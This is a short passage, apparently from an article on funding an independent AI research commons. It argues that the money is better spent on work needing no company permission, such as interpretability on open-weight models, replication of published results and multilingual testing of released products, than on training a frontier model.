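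Training a new frontier model is much harder to fund. Konwinski puts the full cost in the billions, and a commons that succeeded would add another developer to the race and more people who could leak its work. If it didn't train its own model, it would rely on the companies' models, and outsiders would still need an invitation or a law to examine usage records and unreleased models. The money would therefore go furthest on work that needs no permission, such as interpretability on open-weight models, repeating companies' published results and testing released products in many languages.
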